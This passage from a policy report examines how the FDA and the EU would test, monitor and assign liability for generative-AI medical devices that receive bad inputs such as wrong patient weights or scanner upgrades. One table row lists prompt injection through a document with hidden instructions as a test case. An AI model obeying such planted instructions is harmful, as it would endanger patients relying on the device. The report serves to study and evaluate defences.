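| Quantitative analysis | Weight-based doses, unit conversions and implausible values | A five-year-old who weighs 44 kg |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence | A question that the available evidence can't answer |
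| Scope | Prompt injection and requests outside the intended use | A document with hidden instructions |
| Agent skills | Recognition of tool errors, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions | A failed laboratory lookup |

The tests would also penalise excessive caution. A device that refuses too many proper requests would fail the test of scope, and one that sends every patient to the emergency department would do badly on a separate test of escalation.

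How useful the tests are depends on the cases they include. Kraishan found that agents notice error messages much more often than silently wrong values, so a test of tool errors that used only explicit messages would make agents look safer than they are. A test of implausible values should include believable errors as well as absurd ones such as a weight of 4,000 kg.

The company would have to test the final device as patients or clinicians use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Testing the whole device is the right way to judge safety. If an input gate reliably stops the 44 kg weight, it doesn't matter much that the model would have accepted it. But a good score for the whole device doesn't show whether the gate or the model was responsible. If the gate caught every test case, the results wouldn't show how the model performs on inputs that get past the gate. Companies could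 measure this by repeating the tests with the gate switched off.

### How much testing would a device need?

The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The least independent devices give general information. In order of increasing independence, others direct someone to take an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

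According to Innolitics, the FDA places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the resulting risk grid, even though the software only provides information. UpDoc does something similar, and the FDA cleared it without clinical testing. The comparison is imperfect, because UpDoc calculates doses with fixed rules and the grid is for generative AI. But a device that used a language model to set the dose would probably need much more evidence.

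Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether devices for patients carry more risk than devices for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge an output. The agency links this to the independent-review criterion for decision support. The same reasoning applies to inputs, since a doctor may recognise an impossible glucose reading that a newly diagnosed patient might miss.

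After the standard tests, a company might have to confirm that the device works in practice. The options range from tests on past patient data to a prospective study. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. This exposes it to real staff mistakes, but those are rare. If one weight in 1,000 is wrong, a shadow run of 3,000 orders would include about three wrong weights, too few to measure how often the device catches them. Standard tests can include hundreds of them, so companies would need both kinds of test.

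### More uncertainty before launch, more monitoring after

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices and rely more on monitoring after launch. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real cases and watching for drift. The agency asks whether automated supervisors could do some of this monitoring.

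Innolitics supports the trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It has a commercial interest, since it builds such systems for clients. The argument is strongest for common faults and drift, and weaker for rare bad inputs, because sampled reviews usually miss them or find them too late. A company that wants to launch with less evidence should therefore at least have limits that work from the first day, such as UpDoc's cap on dose changes.

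Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. According to the FDA's page for the discussion paper, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and doesn't address whether the agency has the necessary authority. Public comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington writes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

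### What about the company behind the model?

A manufacturer may build its device on a general-purpose model from another company, the foundation model provider. In the discussion paper, the FDA says the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. The provider could choose to give the FDA a confidential file about its model, and manufacturers could cite the file with permission. The file might describe the training data and known failures in healthcare, and include a commitment to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that manufacturers would still have to show that their own devices were safe and effective.

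The file would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that providers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Manufacturers could instead ask for some of it in their contracts, but a small manufacturer may have little bargaining power with a large AI company. A contract also doesn't help if the provider doesn't know how its model handles a child's weight in pounds.

Updates are the most immediate problem. A provider can change its model without the manufacturer doing anything, and guessing rates have changed sharply between recent releases. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. One technical control is to stay on a fixed version of the model until the manufacturer has tested the next one. Innolitics has proposed another, repeating a set of tests every night. If those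 tests included weights in pounds, missing results and failed tool calls, the manufacturer could learn within a day that an update had made its device worse at noticing them.

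## Who should answer for a bad input that gets through?

Answering for a bad input can mean preventing it, watching for others like it, or compensating a patient it harms, and these duties can be split between parties. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, has a similar policy that liability for medical AI should fall on those best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Under both principles, the responsible party depends on the input.

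### What each party knows and can change

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model provider | How it trained the model, and when the model changes | How readily the model questions an input | The patients, and often the finished product |
| Manufacturer | The intended use and the test results | The input gate, the screens and the instructions | A hospital's data and equipment, unless the hospital shares the details |
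| Deployer | Its own scales, scanners, records and staff | Equipment, procedures and whether the tool runs at all | The model's training and internal workings |
| Clinician | The patient | The order for this patient | Patterns across many patients |

A scale that shows only kilograms is probably the cheapest protection against the 44 kg entry, and the hospital chooses its scales. But the manufacturer can foresee that some nurses will enter pounds, and it only has to build a check of weight against age once. Suppose the check costs $200,000 and 400 hospitals use the product, or $500 per hospital. If each hospital spent $20,000 building its own, the total would be $8 million, and the poorest hospitals would probably go without.

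The doctor could also catch this error, since a 20 kg five-year-old doesn't look like a 44 kg child, but only if the doctor reads the number. The foundation model provider could train its model to question such weights, but the provider may not know that anyone is using the model to dose children.

The hospital is much more clearly responsible for the 24 kg weight from another child's record. The weight would pass the manufacturer's age check, and few doctors could tell 20 kg from 24 kg by eye. The hospital controls the wristbands, the scales and the connection between them. The manufacturer could help mainly by making its software reject weights that arrive without a source.

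An unannounced scanner upgrade is different because it affects many patients at once. Suppose an engineer installs new software on a CT scanner overnight, and the images become slightly smoother. Radiologists see nothing wrong, but a tool that finds lung nodules starts to miss 20% of them instead of 10%. Of the four parties, only the hospital could know about the upgrade, and its imaging department may know while its AI committee doesn't.

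The manufacturer can make that gap less dangerous with an input gate that holds or flags scans from any untested version of the scanner's software. Scan files usually record the version.

A single radiologist or hospital would struggle to notice the extra misses. A radiologist who reads five scans with nodules a month would see the tool's misses rise from one every two months to one a month. A hospital with 20 such scans would go from two misses a month to four, but even without the upgrade it would get four or more in about 13% of months. If 100 hospitals of that size had the same upgrade and pooled their counts, misses would rise from about 200 a month to 400, an increase far too large to be chance. The manufacturer is therefore best placed to measure the upgrade's effect, though the hospital is best placed to report that the upgrade happened.

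### What the parties want from the FDA

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The telehealth group ATA Action also called for manufacturers to be held accountable, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026).

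Much of the argument over monitoring dates from an earlier FDA request about how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups replied that monitoring was needed but was the manufacturers' job, and that many hospitals lacked the resources for it. The American Hospital Association asked for risk-based standards that would apply to vendors and developers after deployment (AHA, 2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association also told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive".

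Device makers resisted new duties, arguing that the FDA's current rules for products on the market are sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. That is hard to accept for bad inputs, because the current rules depend heavily on incident reports, which gave no warning of about half the recalls that Ren and colleagues studied.

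The hospitals' case is stronger but incomplete. Manufacturers know more about their models, but they can't investigate a scanner upgrade that nobody has told them about. The hospitals have a good argument on cost. A manufacturer that does the monitoring will presumably charge for it, but all its customers share the expense, so a small rural hospital doesn't have to hire its own analyst.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, foundation model providers and health systems, wants the FDA's risk ratings to account for any human who reviews the output before it reaches the patient, including that person's qualifications. This is reasonable if the reviewer can catch the error. But if the FDA asks less of a manufacturer because a doctor reviews each dose, the doctor takes on some of the responsibility, even for errors the doctor can't see, such as the 24 kg weight.

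The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Under its standing policy, developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and an institution that forces doctors to use a tool must accept liability if the mandate prevents the doctors from reducing the risk. The American College of Radiology asked for risk controls that depend on context and for clinical monitoring, according to Targeted News Service.

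This leaves open what should happen when the manufacturer doesn't control the foundation model. The FDA asked for comments on that problem, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*.

### The EU AI Act's duty on input data

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility more explicitly. It uses "provider" for the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so the provider of an AI medical device is usually its manufacturer. AI medical devices count as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for most diagnostic software.

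To the extent that deployers control a high-risk system's input data, Article 26(4) requires them to ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose.

| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Specify the input data where appropriate | Ensure that the data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Errors | Analyse foreseeable misuse and make the system as resilient to errors as possible | Use the system according to the instructions |
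| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Monitor its operation, report risks and suspend use if necessary |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 26(4) fits the scanner upgrade better than the weight error, because representativeness is a property of many inputs together, and changing the scanner changes all of the hospital's scans. For the weight error, a court might decide that another child's weight isn't "relevant" to this child, or it might rely instead on the hospital's duty to follow the instructions, if those require a measured weight.

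A hospital controls its scanners and weight fields, but it has little control over readings that patients type into an app at home. Because the duty depends on control, responsibility for those readings falls mostly on the provider, which designs the app.

These duties don't apply yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly, so the table may not describe hospitals' final duties.

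### Compensation under the EU's new liability rules

A patient can't claim compensation under the AI Act itself. The new Product Liability Directive covers that for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so a patient has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. Several of its rules bear on software:

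- Software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, if the cause is an update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and a foundation model could count as a component.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

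When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. A family whose child received 660 mg could argue that a dosing tool should withstand a mix-up of units. A case over the 24 kg weight would be much weaker, because the number looked normal and the software handled it as anyone could expect. The family would probably have to sue the hospital for negligence under national law instead. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when they involve AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

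For the scanner upgrade, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the tool. Scanners get new software regularly, so a nodule detector that fails silently after an upgrade could well be defective. The hospital's failure to report the upgrade would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer could try to recover some of the money from the hospital. Patients therefore don't have to work out which company or department made the decisive mistake.

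Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. A hospital could therefore have two tools of the same kind under different liability rules for years.

### A US clinician who relied on a faulty output

US malpractice law compares a clinician's conduct with the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful clinician would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through the possible combinations of AI advice and doctors' decisions. A doctor who injures a patient by following advice that departs from the standard of care risks liability, but one who follows advice that matches the standard generally doesn't, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

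A dose of 660 mg is far outside the standard for a child who weighs 20 kg, so the doctor can't simply blame the software. If the child's weight is wrongly recorded as 24 kg, the doctor prescribes the usual 15 mg/kg for a weight that looks normal. The family would struggle to show that the doctor was careless or that a 20% overdose did any harm.

The hospital can be liable for the nurse's typing error because employers generally answer for their employees' negligence. In many states, it also has its own duty to provide safe systems. A well-known test for negligence comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. It treats a party as negligent if it fails to take a precaution when:

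- B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss

If kilogram-only scales cost a hospital $2,000 a year and would remove a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 injury, the hospital should buy them, because the expected loss they prevent (P × L) is $10,000 a year. The same test would rarely require staff to weigh every child a second time before every painkiller.

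Suing the manufacturer is harder in the US than it will be in the EU. State courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. A line in the manual such as "check that weights are in kilograms" could therefore protect the manufacturer in court even if it prevents little harm to children.

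A manufacturer's liability also depends on whether and how the FDA reviewed its device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which include most AI devices, generally don't get that protection, and neither does software exempt from device regulation.

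Ignoring an AI system's warning can also make jurors more likely to find a doctor liable. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when no AI was used. Telling jurors how often the system's flags were false weakened the effect. A doctor who overrides a weight alert could face the same risk, even at a hospital where nine in ten such alerts are false.

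### Can hospitals carry the responsibility?

The argument for holding deployers responsible is that only they see local data. At a 2024 meeting of FDA advisers, the informatics professor Peter Elkin called local governance "probably the most important thing" because values differ between places. RAPS reports that the advisers debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable.

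Many hospitals have not fully tested their predictive models. In the survey by Nong and colleagues, 61% of hospitals had tested their models' accuracy on local data, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money, and those that could build their own models, were more likely to test. Most of the hospitals got models from the company that supplied their record system, so they relied on products whose internal workings they couldn't inspect.

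The US health department's technology office reported better, more recent figures in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). About four in five hospitals with predictive AI evaluated its accuracy in 2024, and a similar share monitored it after launch, so lack of capacity is a weaker excuse than the first survey suggests. But these figures are self-reported, and a hospital can evaluate accuracy on thousands of clean records without learning how its tool handles a wrong patient weight.

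Monitoring may also be getting cheaper. Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, describes a method from Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, who thinks private practices can use it at scale:

1. A language model extracts the findings from each radiologist's report.
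2. Software compares them with the output of the AI tool and sorts the cases into agreements and disagreements.
3. A radiologist reviews a sample of both groups.
4. The practice uses the results to estimate the error rate for all cases.

Suppose the software finds 500 disagreements among 10,000 scans. A radiologist reviews 100 disagreements and 100 agreements, and finds that the tool was wrong in 40 of the disagreements and one of the agreements. The estimated total is 500 × 40% + 9,500 × 1% = 295 errors. The 95 errors estimated from agreements are very uncertain, because one error in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%.

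This method would suit the scanner upgrade, because disagreements would rise when the tool began to miss nodules that radiologists reported. It would do little to catch a scan filed under the wrong patient's name, because the radiologist and the tool would both assess the same wrong image and their findings would match.

### Can clinicians be the last check?

In its guidance *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, holds that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. This position makes sense because a clinician who can't be blamed for giving a child a bad dose has less reason to look at the child first.

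But a clinician's attention is limited. Wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, and clinicians who receive mostly false alerts learn to override them. A human operator can then end up taking the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the title phrase of *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) to describe this.

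It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for an error that was visible on the screen if the doctor had time to look and the authority to stop the order. The 44 kg weight can meet those conditions, but the 24 kg weight can't. The scanner upgrade can't either, because a single radiologist sees too few nodules to notice the extra misses. A hospital that makes a doctor sign for 300 AI outputs a day shares the blame for the errors the doctor misses.

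### Contracts and notice of changes

Contracts can move responsibility away from the party best able to prevent an error. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that protected the makers of medical record software from liability, even when users had followed the makers' instructions. The reasoning was that clinicians should spot the software's mistakes. Under the new EU directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured patient, but companies can still decide among themselves who ultimately pays.

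Contracts are more useful for ensuring that each party hears about changes. One expert quoted by MedTech Dive expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices evolve. A hospital that wanted to avoid surprises could ask for four commitments:

- The foundation model provider gives the manufacturer notice of each new version and keeps the old one available during testing.
- The manufacturer tells the hospital what changed and how the device performed on bad inputs before and after.
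- The scanner company tells the hospital before it installs new software.
- The hospital tells the manufacturer about new scanners, new software versions and changes to record fields.

The third commitment would do the most to prevent the unannounced scanner upgrade, but it belongs in a contract that has nothing to do with AI. The first is the hardest to get, because a hospital usually has no contract with the foundation model provider. In the EU, the AI Act would help, because it requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs.

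US hospitals may soon get less information about the predictive tools in their record software. Federal rules require makers of certified record software to tell users how these tools were developed and tested. The Medical Group Management Association is concerned that a proposed rule, HTI-5, would affect those requirements, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

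### Guidance for hospitals

The Consumer Technology Association told the FDA that there were few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI tools in healthcare, and how. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, have since tried to fill part of that gap with joint guidance. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends that hospitals set up formal governance, assess risks and bias, monitor quality continuously, train staff and report AI safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them.

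Confidential reporting could be especially useful for bad inputs. A hospital that finds one child's weight entered in pounds might treat it as one nurse's mistake, but if ten hospitals each reported such a case, the manufacturer would have a reason to add the age check. But the guidance is voluntary and leaves each hospital to decide who does the work. For the scanner upgrade, a governance committee helps only if the imaging department knows it has to tell the committee about new software and someone on the committee can switch off the nodule tool that day.
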